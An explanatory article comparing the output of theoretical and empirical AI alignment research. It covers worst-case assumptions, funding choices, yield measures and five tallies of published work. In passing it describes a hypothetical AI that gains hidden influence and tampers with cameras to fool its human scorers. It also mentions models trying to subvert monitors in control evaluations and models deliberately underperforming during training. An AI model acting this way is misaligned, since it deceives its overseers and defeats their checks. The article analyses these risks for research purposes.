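# Comparing the output of theoretical and empirical AI alignment research

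## Theoretical and empirical alignment research, and why people compare them

AI alignment research is the study of how to make artificial intelligence systems pursue what their developers and users intend. The British government's AI Security Institute, which funds such work, uses a somewhat wider definition. Its *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* also includes avoiding harmful side effects and keeping a system under human oversight and control.

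The difficulty comes from how developers build modern systems. They adjust a large language model's billions of numerical weights until it scores well in training, rather than writing its behaviour line by line, and a model can score well for reasons nobody wanted. For example, it might learn to produce answers that look right to the people grading it, which becomes a problem when they cannot check the answers. According to *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026), newer models behave better than older ones on several measures, but not by enough to keep up with the higher stakes that come with greater capability.

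Some alignment researchers use mathematics and conceptual argument, while others run experiments on real models. The two groups often apply to the same funders, and some in each group doubt that the other's work will matter, so people keep asking which has produced more.

### Theoretical and empirical agendas

A research agenda is a line of work with a shared problem, method and account of how success would help. A theoretical agenda mainly produces definitions, theorems, models and arguments.

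The best-known example is agent foundations, long associated with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in California. Its researchers try to define agency, goals, reasoning and self-modification precisely enough to prove theorems about them. The 2025 Shallow Review, an annual survey that sorts technical safety papers by agenda, describes these concepts as building blocks that plans for aligning a superintelligence might need. The work looks much like mathematics. Alex Altair (2025), in *Agent foundations*, reports spending days reading maths books, pacing, and trying to formulate and prove theorems, without ever feeling that an experiment was the missing piece.

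A second theoretical agenda is to prove asymptotic guarantees, which state that a safety procedure will meet a given specification in the limit, with enough good human data, training time or network capacity. Statisticians similarly prove that an estimate converges on the true value as the sample grows. Such a proof does not necessarily show how much data is enough in practice, which requires a further result about the speed of convergence.

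An empirical agenda mainly produces experiments on trained models, and methods or tools tested on those models. One example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which developers use to turn raw language models into assistants. People compare or rate a model's answers, a second model learns to predict those ratings, and further training pushes the first model towards answers with high predicted ratings. Another example is interpretability, in which researchers examine the numbers a network computes between input and output and try to work out what they represent. One practical product is a probe, a small detector that checks a model's internal activity for signs that it is doing something harmful.

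### The worst-case assumption

Many theoretical agendas require a method to work even if the AI system is as uncooperative or badly behaved as it could be, a rule that outsiders tend to find excessive. Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that does theoretical work, applies this rule in *My research methodology* (2021). He alternates between inventing a training method and inventing a plausible story in which it fails badly.

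He applies this to a system trained on human judgement, a relative of RLHF. The AI watches the world through cameras and learns to predict what they will show after any action it might take. People score the predicted videos, a model learns to predict the scores, and the AI searches for plans whose videos score well. If the AI understands the world better than the scorers do, some plans will gain it influence in ways that no human viewer could notice. The AI could use that influence to tamper with the cameras so that they show a pleasant but false scene. The search settles on tampering because the false scene can score higher than any real outcome.

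Christiano does not know whether or when this would happen, and accepts that it could take a long time. But the story is consistent with everything he knows about the world, and under his rule that is enough to reject the method and look for another. An experimenter would be more likely to ask how often current models do anything like this, and how to make them do it less.

Convenience is a large part of the rule's appeal. It is quicker to think of one way an algorithm could fail than to find out how it behaves in practice, and the theorist can work with toy cases, since the method has to survive those too. A method that passes may also work for future systems whose design nobody can yet predict. But the rule sets a much higher bar, and Christiano put the chance of finding a strategy that seems to meet it at only 25–50%.

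Buck Shlegeris, another alignment researcher, thinks people conflate several justifications for worst-case assumptions, which he separates in *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* (2021). One is that a scheme that works in the worst case will also work in easier conditions. Cryptographers assume for this reason that an eavesdropper reads every message, though they know this is usually false. A different justification applies when a capable AI is looking for gaps in its overseers' checks, because a single remaining gap can then be fatal. Shlegeris warns against applying the second argument to the training process, which does not select for dangerous models. If half of the models that training could produce are aligned, the developers have an even chance of getting an aligned one, so the risk depends on how common the bad models are.

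Another justification on his list is about where effort matters most. If the chance of a good outcome is p = 1/(1 + e^−(a − d)), where a is the alignment progress made and d is the difficulty of the problem, then the slope of p with respect to a is p(1 − p). The slope is 0.25 when p is one half and about 0.01 when p is 1% or 99%, so a little progress raises the chance of a good outcome about 25 times as much when p is one half. This gives people who expect things to go well a reason to work on scenarios worse than the ones they expect, and people who expect disaster a reason to work on better ones.

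An agenda is theoretical because of what it produces and worst-case because of how hard a test its methods have to pass, so it can be one without the other. UK AISI's *Learning Theory* sets out a theoretical area that studies how training shapes the way a model generalises, and an adversary's worst-case prompt is only one way that generalisation can go wrong. Empirical work can also use worst-case assumptions. In a control evaluation, experimenters treat a model as if it were trying to subvert its monitors, then measure whether the monitors hold. Shallow Review's *Heuristic explanations*, a survey entry on ARC's line of work, also separates the two properties, since it is listed under theory and has "Worst Case" under a separate label for the target case. The distinction matters when comparing agendas because a worst-case agenda rejects proposals that a more lenient one would publish as progress,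 so a short list of results may be due to the stricter test rather than to the use of theory.

### Who needs the comparison

Donors need to compare theoretical and empirical alignment research because they cannot fund everything. In early 2025 Open Philanthropy, a large American funder since renamed Coefficient Giving, invited proposals in 21 areas of technical safety and expected to spend roughly $40 million over five months. Most of the areas in its *Request for Proposals* (2025) call for experiments. One is for theory about why models generalise well or badly and how likely they are to scheme. The funder said it would set a high bar for conceptual work on AI risk and for new "moonshots" aimed at superintelligence. But it also argued that many current techniques would probably fail once AI systems could outsmart their overseers, and that lasting ones seemed to require a more principled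 theory of how AI systems behave. The call does not state how much weight the funder gives each kind of work, but any division of the budget implies a weighting.

Public institutes face the same choice when they set a programme. UK AISI's Alignment Project, with £27 million in total funding, drew more than 800 applications and chose 60, in fields from mathematics and learning theory to economics and cognitive science. Its staff screened every submission for relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability and the capability of the team. A proof about learning algorithms and a plan to test a monitoring tool will score differently on actionability, so deciding how much weight to give that criterion is partly deciding how much theory to fund. According to UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Research Agenda*, the institute deliberately chose areas that it thought the AI safety community underrated.

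The comparison affects how researchers spend their careers. Richard Ngo, who worked at DeepMind and later in AI governance, was fairly dismissive of agent foundations for his first five years in AI safety. He has since moved into it, and explains why in *What just happened* (2026), a retrospective on the field.

### Three questions about yield

These people all want to know some version of an agenda's yield:

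yield = value of output ÷ resources spent

Output here means anything an agenda produces that others can use, whether a paper, a method, a concept, a proof, a negative result or a trained researcher. Resources can be money or full-time equivalents (FTEs), where one FTE is one person's full working time for a year. People use the formula to answer three questions that have different answers.

Average yield is everything an agenda has produced so far divided by everything that has gone into it. A tally of past papers or methods is an attempt to approximate it.

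Marginal yield is the value that the next dollar or researcher would add, and a donor deciding today needs this figure. *Room for more funding*, from Effective Altruism Concepts, explains that if extra funding brings diminishing returns, an estimate based on past average effectiveness will overstate what new money can do. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry on *Diminishing returns* extends the point to scientific research programmes, where the first $500,000 probably does more good than an increase from $4.5 million to $5 million.

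Comparisons also have to account for the chance of a rare large success. In a 2016 essay on "hits-based giving", Open Philanthropy said it was willing to fund work more than 90% likely to fail if the expected value was high enough, because it suspected that a few enormous successes account for much of philanthropy's total impact. Coefficient Giving now makes the same case by analogy with venture capital. If that is right, a research agenda can seem unproductive for most of its life and still have been a good bet.

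Two invented agendas show how the answers come apart. Neither stands for theory or experiment.

| | Agenda A | Agenda B |
|---|---|---|
| Spent so far | $100 million | $10 million |
| Value produced so far | 300 units | 10 units |
| Average yield, per $1 million | 3 units | 1 unit |
| Ordinary output from the next $10 million | 10 units | 25 units |
| Chance that the next $10 million brings a breakthrough worth 1,000 units | 1% | none |
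| Expected marginal yield, per $1 million | 2 units | 2.5 units |

Agenda A has the better record, with three units of output to agenda B's one. But A has already finished its easy projects, while B's early money went into training people and building tools, and B is now ready to produce results. The next $10 million would yield an expected 25 units from B and 20 from A (10 of ordinary output, plus 10 from a 1% chance of a breakthrough worth 1,000), so B is the better choice for that money. A donor who believes that only a breakthrough would be enough would still choose A, because B has no chance of one.

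The marginal ranking is also fragile. If A's chance of a breakthrough were 2% instead of 1%, its expected output would rise to 30 units, ahead of B again. Nobody could tell a 1% chance from a 2% chance using a record of past papers, so the donor is relying on judgement.

### The common claim and the common reply

The common claim is that theory has produced little usable work, meaning roughly work that a developer could apply to a real model. Ajeya Cotra, who has long worked on AI risk, made a version of this claim in an online discussion in 2022. She expected the vast majority of the remaining technical work to be empirical, both in person-hours and in the credit it would eventually deserve for reducing the risk of an AI takeover. She was quite sceptical of most theoretical alignment research she had seen. The main exception was ARC's research, where she declared a conflict of interest because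 ARC's founder is her husband. She also thought there was much less good empirical work than there could be. Her position is mostly about future work and which researchers she would back, so it bears more on marginal yield than on the historical average.

Others make the claim about the record itself. In the comments under *Agent foundations reminds me of continental philosophy* (2026), one reader points out that theorists have been able to develop mathematics that supposedly applies to any agent since 2014, and to apply it to capable language models since 2022. The reader asks why nobody has checked whether ChatGPT uses logical induction, or whether Gemini updates its beliefs as one of the theories describes. Some theorists partly agree. A commenter under Ngo's retrospective, who came up with the main result of a well-known agent-foundations paper on cooperation, sees little connection between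 the field and the AI systems that companies are now building, and calls the field "only" an extremely fun branch of mathematics and philosophy. Even Christiano, who argued in 2021 for starting with theory, gave roughly even odds at the time that no big theoretical insights were coming and that only empirical work mattered.

The first part of the common reply is that theoretical research was a tiny field. Ngo writes that in 2017 Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $3.75 million, compared with almost $10 million for university groups and $30 million for OpenAI. Another commenter on his post argues that hardly anyone has seriously tried to build a physics-like theory of intelligence, compared with the effort spent on optimising deep learning. A small budget explains why theory produced little in total, but does not by itself explain why it produced little value per dollar. This part of the reply better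 supports the case for further funding, since the field's easier discoveries may not have been made yet.

The second part is that theory aims further ahead. Altair holds that agent foundations studies powerful artificial agents, which do not exist yet, and that experiments on existing models would not help with his questions because those models do not display the phenomenon. Ngo, who openly says he is now promoting his own field, sees agent foundations as the only part of alignment that consistently seeks the sort of new concepts that past scientific revolutions rested on. A defender of theory in the discussion of *Agent foundations reminds me of continental philosophy* argues that it is better to mostly fail at problems that would matter if solved than to solve problems that are very unlikely to help.

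In *Returning to ARC* (2026), written when he returned as its executive director, Christiano estimates the odds and benefits of a bet of this kind. He guesses that there is a 20–30% chance that existing alignment and control methods will break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman. ARC's theoretical programme is meant as a backup for that case. He gives it about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals in time, close to the odds that Open Philanthropy had said it could accept. Counting smaller benefits too, he thinks ARC's next few years of work might reduce the risk of an AI takeover by a couple of percent in relative terms, for instance from 20% to 19.6%. He considers that an exceptional return, and thinks that if the bet is a bad one, there is a significant chance ARC will find out within six to twelve months.

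## The attempts to count what each agenda has produced

Christiano's figures are forecasts about one programme. Finding out what alignment research has produced so far requires a systematic count of outputs by agenda or organisation, and people have made five substantial attempts at one since 2016. Some wanted to help donors choose between charities, while others wanted to introduce newcomers to the field or trace its history. None set out to compare theoretical and empirical research, so their counts allow only an indirect comparison.

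### Weighing organisations against their budgets

A writer who goes by Larks reviewed the field every year from 2016 to 2021, and likened the job to a securities analyst's. For the last review, Larks looked at what each organisation had produced between December 2020 and November 2021, commented individually on the most relevant pieces, and compared the organisation's total output with its spending to get a sense of average cost-effectiveness, which means the same as average yield. Larks also compared each organisation's reserves with its next budget to get a rough idea of how urgently it needed money.

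Larks had spending data for only some of the organizations. MIRI had spent about $7.5 million in 2021, and the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at the University of California, Berkeley, had spent $1.25 million. The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford could not share its finances, apparently because the university had banned it from fundraising, and Larks had no figures for the safety budgets of OpenAI or DeepMind.

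The lists of output were just as uneven. Larks discussed a dozen CHAI papers and posts but warned that these were only a sample, whereas a small organisation with a single report would be covered in full. The review included four pieces from MIRI: a mathematical theory of time and causation by Scott Garrabrant, two written-up discussions about the future of AI, and the announcement of a prize. Most of MIRI's work was not public. Dividing these lists by the budgets would not be sensible, and Larks did not try to.

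Larks instead gave an opinion of each piece, calling Garrabrant's theory of causation "an excellent paper". Larks gave the same praise to a study in which OpenAI researchers worked out what the neurons in part of a vision network were doing, described it in English and rebuilt that part from the description, and to an analysis of how European competition law might apply to cooperation between AI companies. A donor could learn from this that Larks thought highly of all three, but not how many studies of neurons are worth one theory of causation. Any comparison of theoretical and empirical research needs an estimate of that kind.

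Larks warned readers to assume a possible conflict of interest with every organisation in the review, and acknowledged generally not having checked the proofs. As a non-expert, Larks also found wordy pieces much easier to understand and evaluate than technical ones, while believing that the technical ones were much more valuable. This difficulty bears directly on theory, since it left Larks least sure about the work that mattered most to the verdict.

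Larks ended the last review by weighing productivity against resources, a judgement Larks acknowledged was subjective. Larks printed the resulting decision in a simple cipher so that readers could make up their own minds first. The decision was to donate to the Long-Term Future Fund, which supports individual researchers among others. Larks's ranking of past output did not settle where to donate, because many of the organisations doing the best research were companies or already had enough money for their plans, and others disclosed too little for Larks to evaluate them.

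### Counting papers and citations

Jess Riedel and Angelica Deibel also wanted to help donors assess organisations. Their 2020 bibliographic database covers research on the safety of transformative AI, roughly AI powerful enough to change society as a whole. It includes almost no assessment of quality, because they thought importance was too hard for them to judge. They aimed for near-complete coverage of formally written research from 2016 to 2020 by 17 organisations with a safety focus, and found about 360 items. They added about 570 others less systematically, including blog posts, older papers and work from elsewhere. To find papers, they asked the organisations for lists and went through the references in existing reviews.

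When several organisations had supported a paper, Riedel and Deibel split the credit equally. An organisation's total is therefore

total = Σ 1/kᵢ

where the sum runs over its papers and kᵢ is the number of organisations behind paper i. A paper from CHAI alone adds 1 to CHAI's total, while a joint paper from CHAI, FHI and MIRI adds a third to each. They divided citations in the same way. They expected that one organisation sometimes deserved much more of the credit than another, but had no affordable way to find out.

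The largest contributors of technical papers were CHAI, FHI, DeepMind and OpenAI. MIRI was not among them, but it had stopped publishing its research by default, so its absence is weak evidence about how much theoretical work was done. The database does not label papers as theoretical or experimental. Its only two subject labels are "technical safety", which covers agent foundations and logical uncertainty as well as robustness and verification, and "meta safety", which covers forecasting, governance and similar topics. Sorting papers by organisation is a poor substitute, because one organisation can do both kinds of work. In the last year that Larks reviewed, FHI researchers led both a paper proving limits on the harm an imitating agent could do and a set of test questions for measuring how truthful language models are.

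Riedel and Deibel called the drawbacks of counting papers or citations "massive". They wrote that citations measure how much people discuss a paper, and that the most discussed topics on Twitter are not the most important ones either. Papers on the edge of the subject, such as those close to self-driving cars or to the interpretability of ordinary neural networks, can dominate the rankings because they have a wider audience. This probably favours empirical work, since a machine-learning engineer with no interest in superintelligence may still cite a good experiment but has little reason to cite a theorem about self-modifying agents. Readers also disagreed with the compilers about which robustness and verification papers belonged in the database, and one complained that it tended to omit work without a co-author at a safety organisation.

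The database also shows that the apparent trend in technical safety research depends on which outputs are counted. Technical papers from the 17 organisations fell by nearly a third, from 73 in 2019 to 50 in 2020. Including papers from all other organisations reduces the fall to about a tenth, from 92 to 82. Web content, such as blog posts, rose from 125 items to 161 over the same period.

Riedel and Deibel could not explain the drop. Most of it was in conference papers, so the pandemic was a possible cause, but conference papers on governance and forecasting had increased. Organisations also take time to list new papers, and reviews cannot cite papers that appear after them, but neither delay explains why only technical work fell. The dating rule should have raised the count for 2020, because it moved preprints from the year they first appeared to the year they were formally published. *Cheating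 Death in Damascus*, for example, is a decision theory paper that had been available since at least 2017 but counts towards 2020. They did not regard their data as strong evidence for any of the explanations, and decided not to study trends for individual organisations until they understood the problem.

A blog post is usually a smaller piece of research than a paper, as they pointed out, so adding the two would not have fixed the count. Whether to count papers or posts matters more for some agendas than others, because theorists and experimenters publish in different places.

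### Sorting articles by their text

The best evidence on where each group publishes comes from *Understanding AI alignment research* by Kirchner, Smith and colleagues (2022). To make a confusing literature easier for newcomers to enter, they collected material including books, blogs and transcripts of talks. Their main analysis used the two largest sources: 2,138 posts from the Alignment Forum, a curated discussion site for alignment researchers, and 707 papers from arXiv, a server where computer scientists post papers before or instead of formal publication.

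The researchers derived the categories from the articles' text. They used a language model to turn each article's title and abstract into a list of 768 numbers, so that articles on similar subjects got similar numbers. For forum posts without an abstract, they used the opening paragraphs. K-means, a standard procedure, then sorted the articles into five groups. It places five centres among the articles, assigns each article to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average position of its articles, and repeats the last two steps until the groups stop changing. The researchers chose the number of groups, and looked at who had written the articles in each group before naming it.

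The largest group, with 988 articles, was "alignment foundations", research that tries to formalize the field's concepts. "Value alignment", on how to extract human preferences and keep AI systems from acting against them, had 670. "Tool alignment", on systems that turn an input into an output, such as language models, had 593. There were 567 articles on agents that act in an environment and 383 on governance.

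Kirchner and colleagues found that work in the groups they called theoretical (foundations, value alignment and governance) mostly appeared on the Alignment Forum, while work in the two applied groups mostly appeared on arXiv. Whether theorists or experimenters look more prolific can therefore depend on whether a comparison counts forum posts or arXiv papers, even if neither group has done more or better work.

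The articles also differ in how much labour goes into them. A forum post usually has one author or a small team, whereas some of the arXiv papers have more than 60. Part of the difference is technical, since not all forum users could add co-authors until 2019. To measure how unevenly researchers contributed, the team used the Gini coefficient, better known as a measure of income inequality:

G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |xᵢ − xⱼ| / (2n²x̄)

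Here xᵢ is the number of articles by researcher i, n is the number of researchers and x̄ is the average number per researcher. The coefficient is zero if everyone writes the same number and approaches one if a single person in a large field writes everything. Foundations stood out because a few people wrote a disproportionate share of it. Its five most prolific authors have 444 articles, up to 45% of the articles in the group, and Stuart Armstrong alone has 154. The top five in tool alignment have 75, or at most 13%. An article count of theoretical output therefore partly reflects how often a few people post.

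The team's arXiv papers also fell sharply in number after 2019, while forum posts kept increasing. The team suspected that its collection, which extended a list Riedel and Deibel had made in 2020, was missing papers, so it trained a simple classifier to find them. The classifier learned to tell the alignment papers already in the collection from 1,679 other papers that they cited. On papers held back for testing, it had an AUC of 0.75, meaning it would rank a random alignment paper above a random cited one about three times in four, where guessing would do so half the time. When the team ran it over arXiv's main artificial intelligence category and kept the papers that scored above a threshold, the drop disappeared and papers rose as fast as posts.

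That makes an incomplete search the most likely reason for the original fall, and something similar may have happened to Riedel and Deibel. The new curve is not very reliable either. The classifier accepted 4,621 papers, more than six times the original 707, and because most work in that arXiv category has nothing to do with alignment, a modest error rate could admit many irrelevant papers. It did reliably reject a batch of quantum physics papers, but those are easy to tell apart from alignment papers.

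The groups do not exactly match the division between theoretical and empirical research. Kirchner and colleagues warned that articles with similar wording may not share a method or a research agenda. A proof about language models and an experiment on them might well end up in the same group.

### Counting by agenda

The yearly Shallow Review is the only one of the five tallies that sorts work by research agenda, so it comes closest to what a comparison needs. It has grown from about 200 links in 2023 to about 300 in 2024 and about 800 in Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*. The reviewers attribute the last jump to searching harder and to the field's growth. The harder search must account for most of it, since they put the field's growth at around 20% a year, which would have taken 300 links to 360. No 2026 edition seems to have appeared by early December 2026.

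The 2025 edition covers the year to 30 November 2025. According to the survey's *Methodology*, the team gathered more than 3,000 candidate links from arXiv, research forums, newsletters and conference pages. They used language models to discard irrelevant links and suggest an agenda for the rest. This first pass missed things systematically, so they went through the results again by hand. They divided the work into around 70 agendas, spent about two hours on each entry, and asked 50 technical researchers to quickly check the parts they knew. Arb Research describes its reviewers as non-specialists in almost all of the material.

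The counts below are a selection and don't cover every agenda. They use the previous section's definitions of theoretical and empirical.

| Agenda | Kind | What its researchers do | Outputs listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent foundations | Theoretical | Define agency, goals and related concepts | 10 |
| Behaviour alignment theory | Theoretical | Use formal models to predict traits such as power-seeking | 10 |
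| Heuristic explanations | Theoretical | Formalise explanations of what a network does | 5 |
| Tiling agents | Theoretical | Study whether a self-modifying agent keeps its goals | 4 |
| Asymptotic guarantees | Theoretical | Prove that a safety process works in the limit | 4 |
| Red-teaming | Empirical | Attack current models to see what they do | 57 |
| Sparse coding | Empirical | Split a network's activity into simpler features | 44 |
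| Control | Empirical | Get useful work from models that may be hostile | 22 |
| Unlearning | Empirical | Remove dangerous knowledge from a model | 18 |
| Self-replication tests | Empirical | Check whether a model can copy itself elsewhere | 3 |

The survey lists 65 outputs for the nine agendas under its theory heading, only eight more than for red-teaming alone. It would be hard to argue from these counts that theorists published as much as experimenters in 2025. The survey's staff estimates, often given as ranges like "1-10", are too vague to show whether theorists also produced less per person.

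The counts are also less reliable than they look, because every link counts as one output. The ten outputs for agent foundations include a technical paper on games, an essay about what kind of subject agent foundations is, and a retrospective on a fellowship. The 57 for red-teaming include a post about the research that Open Philanthropy wanted to fund, and two titles that appear twice. The same work can also be listed under several agendas. One sketch of how debate between AI systems could support a safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe) appears under three, only one of which is theoretical. That agenda has only four outputs, so removing the sketch would cut its total by a quarter.

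Comparing one year with another is harder still. The team revised the top level of its classification for 2025, split or merged many agendas, and expects to have to revise the classification again. An agenda's count could rise because more people worked on it, because the reviewers searched better, or because another agenda was merged into it.

The reviewers' most important warning is that they "mostly capture legible work on legible problems", meaning things one can already write a paper about, even though they try to include early and unclear research. An experimenter who tests a new monitoring tool will usually have something to write a paper about within months, even if the tool fails, whereas a theorist who spends a year finding out that a definition does not work may have only a page of notes. But the reviewers also miss plenty of empirical work, such as the small adjustments that engineers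 make to a training run, so the net effect on the comparison is uncertain.

A reader found a different kind of error in the entry on AE Studio, a company that prototypes neglected alignment ideas. The entry's three outputs linked to real research, but their titles were made up, apparently by a language model. The critique listed beside them did not seem to exist, and its link was an obvious placeholder. Arb Research says that it gave language models only one simple task at a time and watched the results closely. The count of three was still correct because the links were right. The reader could not tell how many other entries had the same problem, so opening the links is a safer way to judge what an agenda produced than relying on the titles.

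### Counting events

A 2026 genealogy of AI safety covers a longer period than any of the other counts. Its compiler recorded 323 events from 2005 to June 2026, such as the founding of an organisation, a grant, a publication or a change of direction, and assigned them to 18 directions of work. Foundations and strategy fell from 67% of events in 2005–2013 to 6% between 2024 and mid-2026, while technical safety rose to about 60%.

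The share of events in foundations and strategy fell from 67% to 6% because other kinds of events increased, while the number in this category hardly changed. The counts are small: six of the nine events in the early period, and about five of the 82 in the latest period once grants and other money are set aside.

The events do not measure research output either. All the events up to 2012 are foundings of organisations, and papers and grants appear only from 2013. The "foundations and strategy" family also combines agent foundations and value learning with forecasting and broad philosophical work on the future of humanity. FHI's opening in 2005 counts as an event for this family, although no one there had yet produced a theoretical or empirical result.

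The compiler states that event counts reflect how much was collected and are a biased guide to how much happened. The events from recent years come from a detailed search of original documents, while much of the early history comes from retrospectives, which leave out small projects that led nowhere. The compiler recommends using money and publications instead to gauge the real level of activity.

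The genealogy has a separate count of publications, based on keyword searches of arXiv. Counting each paper once, it lists 351 safety papers from 2021 and 3,813 from 2025. The second figure is nearly five times the number of links in the Shallow Review for almost the same twelve months. At the 20% annual growth rate given by Arb Research, the field would have roughly doubled in those four years, but the keyword count rose almost elevenfold. The two tallies use different definitions of safety research, and a keyword search also includes papers that merely use a fashionable phrase.

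The counts from such a search depend heavily on the terms used. When the compiler removed the bare word "interpretability" from the query for that direction, the count fell severalfold, because the word had been matching papers from all over machine learning. The search undercounts agent foundations, which barely appears before 2024 because the label is newer than the work. A theorist who wrote about decision theory in 2015 had no reason to use it. Counts also depend on adoption by the wider industry, which is the main reason reinforcement learning from human feedback now returns well over a thousand papers a year.

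A keyword search finds little theory before 2024, partly because it misses papers that used other terms. The event record contains a lot of theory before 2013, partly because there was little else to record. Neither gives a usable estimate of how productive theorists were in either period.

The five tallies are not independent, because some draw on others. Kirchner and colleagues started from Riedel and Deibel's list and added papers from Larks's 2021 review, and the genealogy takes its research milestones for 2024 and 2025 from the Shallow Review. If an early list missed a line of work, the later ones that drew on it may have missed it too.

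### Unpublished research

All five tallies depend on what organisations make public, and some of the most important organisations withhold much of their work. By 2020 MIRI did not publish its research by default. Riedel and Deibel found only a few blog posts from its researchers that year, along with papers that had first appeared as preprints several years earlier. Larks saw strong arguments for the policy but said it made MIRI very difficult to evaluate. MIRI was then the largest organisation devoted purely to alignment and the best-known home of theoretical work, so the tallies lack data on the agenda that people most often accuse of producing little.

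The hidden work may not have been good. In December 2020 MIRI announced that the research directions it had launched in 2017 had been a disappointment and that it was winding them down, which led most of its engineers to leave. Larks had given the secret programme little credit in earlier reviews and so saw no reason to change opinion much. A donor who had assumed that the secrecy concealed important results would have had more reason to do so. The programme also employed many engineers, which suggests that it was not purely mathematical, so it is unclear whether its cost and failure should be attributed to theoretical research.

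Counts of public output also miss empirical work done inside companies. Larks noted in 2021 that an increasing amount of the best work was happening there. In 2025 Arb Research estimated that more than 500 people "in some sense" worked on adjusting models' behaviour after initial training, but it listed only 16 public outputs for that work, some of them from universities. Arb says its survey is off by an unknown factor because it uses only public information. The survey also lists several organisations that were active in 2025 but had no public output that Arb knew of, so a tally would give them zero, as it would an organisation that had closed.

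A little algebra shows how much this could matter. Let E and T be the true outputs of empirical and theoretical research, and let e and t be the shares of each that researchers publish. Even a perfect search of public work would find the ratio

(e × E) / (t × T)

and not E/T. Suppose that the two kinds of research are equally productive, and that experimenters publish 80% of what they find and theorists 20%. The tally would put experiment ahead by four to one. If the shares were the other way round, theory would lead by the same margin. Nobody has measured either share, and they must have changed over the years as MIRI adopted its policy and more of the field moved into companies.

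Output is supposed to be something that others can use, which is a reason to ignore hidden work, but that reason applies better to unpublished theorems than to unpublished training methods. An unpublished theorem helps only the few people who have seen it, so by this standard MIRI's secrecy was a loss of output. When a company improves its training method without publishing it, its customers still get a better-behaved model, so much of what the companies keep to themselves is output that the tallies miss.

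Spending is often easier to see than results. Larks knew roughly what MIRI spent in a year when most of its research was secret, but could say little about what that spending had produced. The table shows what each tally recorded about spending and results.

| Tally | Unit | Period | Inputs recorded | Quality judged? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larks | Organisation, with comments on single papers | Yearly, 2016–2021 | Budgets and reserves, where disclosed | Yes, by one non-expert |
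| Riedel and Deibel | Paper and citation | 2016–2020 for the main count | None | No, beyond a low bar for entry |
| Kirchner and colleagues | Article, grouped by its text | To early 2022 | None | No |
| Shallow Review, 2025 edition | Link, grouped by agenda | December 2024 to November 2025 | Rough staff ranges and names of funders | No, though it links to critiques |
| Genealogy of 2026 | Event, plus keyword counts of papers | 2005 to June 2026 | Grants by direction | No |

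## Which work belongs to an agenda, and what it cost

Working out an agenda's yield requires a list of its outputs and a record of the resources used to produce them. The 2025 Shallow Review is the best source for both because its full table sorts about 770 outputs into 74 agendas and gives rough staff numbers for 63 of those agendas. Anyone who uses it to compare theoretical and empirical research must first decide which agendas are theoretical, and the choice changes the result.

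### Sorting the outputs

The simplest way to identify theoretical work is to count the outputs under the survey's "Theory" heading. There are 65, about 8% of the total. Another way is to count the outputs of agendas labeled "Worst Case", since many theorists assume the worst case. Excluding evaluations, which test models rather than make them safer, 14 agendas have this label, with 143 outputs between them. Only 45 outputs meet both criteria.

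| Rule for what counts as theoretical | Agendas | Outputs |
|---|---|---|
| "Theory" heading | 9 | 65 |
| "Theory" heading, plus the game theory of multiple AI systems | 10 | 77 |
| "Worst Case" label, without evaluations | 14 | 143 |
| "Worst Case" label, with evaluations | 18 | 175 |
| "Theory" heading and "Worst Case" label | 6 | 45 |

The overlap is small because much of the worst-case work is experimental. Reverse engineering, in which researchers try to recover the algorithm that a trained network runs, accounts for 33 of the 143 outputs, and control accounts for another 22. Three of the theory agendas, with 20 outputs in total, have the milder label "Pessimistic".

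The "worst-case" label is also looser than Christiano's worst-case assumption. Arb Research uses it for agendas that would help if alignment is very hard, for instance if AI systems commonly seek power or can deceive their overseers at the first attempt. It calls these labels its best guess. A study of how language models do addition counts as worst-case because it belongs to reverse engineering, although nobody asked whether its method would work on an uncooperative AI.

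The survey also labels each agenda's general approach, but these labels don't separate theoretical from empirical work either. Reverse engineering and tiling agents are both labeled "cognitivist science" and "worst-case", though reverse engineering researchers examine the insides of trained networks and tiling agents researchers study whether an agent that rewrites itself would keep its goals.

The "Theory" heading leaves out 12 outputs on the game theory of multiple AI systems, which the survey puts with other multi-agent work, and *Games for AI Control*, a formal model that it puts under control. The heading also includes a proposal that AI assistants should have a direct line to their developers, and a paper on whether different networks come to represent the world in the same way, which relies partly on measurements of trained models. Classifying the outputs one at a time would be more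 careful, but would still require a decision about work that mixes theory and experiment.

The debate agenda needs both proofs and experiments. Two AI systems argue for different answers to a question, a judge picks a winner, and training rewards the winning system. Researchers hope that true claims are easier to defend than false ones, so that a judge who could not have answered the question alone can still reward honesty. Theorists try to prove that honest arguments win under stated assumptions about the debaters and the judge. Experimenters test whether judges do better after a debate between real models. The survey lists six outputs for debate, including a new protocol with proofs about it, a study of whether AI debate helps people assess controversial claims, and an experiment with language models running on local machines.

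They also include the safety-case sketch that appears under three agendas. Its central claim is that debate training can cap the proportion of a model's outputs that are misaligned, as long as the model does not deliberately underperform during training. The cap can carry over to deployment if training continues there. A proof might establish what successful training leads to, but finding out whether the model is holding back requires work on the model itself. A developer who wanted to make this argument would have to pay for both theoretical and empirical research.

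Moving the whole debate agenda under "Theory" would raise the count from 65 to 70, since one of debate's six outputs, the sketch, is already counted there. The worst-case count has a similar weakness, because the reviewers label agendas, and a paper listed under two agendas can count as both worst-case and average-case. At least four of debate's six outputs, including the protocol, also appear under an agenda labelled "Average Case".

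### Outputs per person

Dividing the number of outputs listed for the year by the estimated FTEs gives a crude yield. Where the survey gives a range of staff, the largest number gives the lowest yield. In the table below, "safeguards" are the filters and monitors that developers put around a running model to block harmful requests and answers. The learning-theoretic agenda is an attempt at a mathematical theory of agents that covers both humans and AI systems and defines what it means for two agents to be aligned.

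| Agenda or group | Outputs | FTEs | Outputs per FTE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning-theoretic agenda | 6 | 3 | 2.0 |
| Theory agendas with staff estimates | 55 | 14–73 | 0.8–3.9 |
| Control | 22 | 5–50 | 0.4–4.4 |
| Sparse coding | 44 | 50–100 | 0.4–0.9 |
| Reverse engineering | 33 | 100–200 | 0.2–0.3 |
| All 14 interpretability agendas | 202 | 384–934 | 0.2–0.5 |
| Safeguards | 6 | 100 or more | 0.06 or less |

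Theory appears to produce more per person than interpretability, even with the highest staff estimate for every theory agenda and the lowest estimates for interpretability. Control is harder to place because its staff estimate is so wide that its output per person could be lower than theory's lowest figure or higher than theory's highest.

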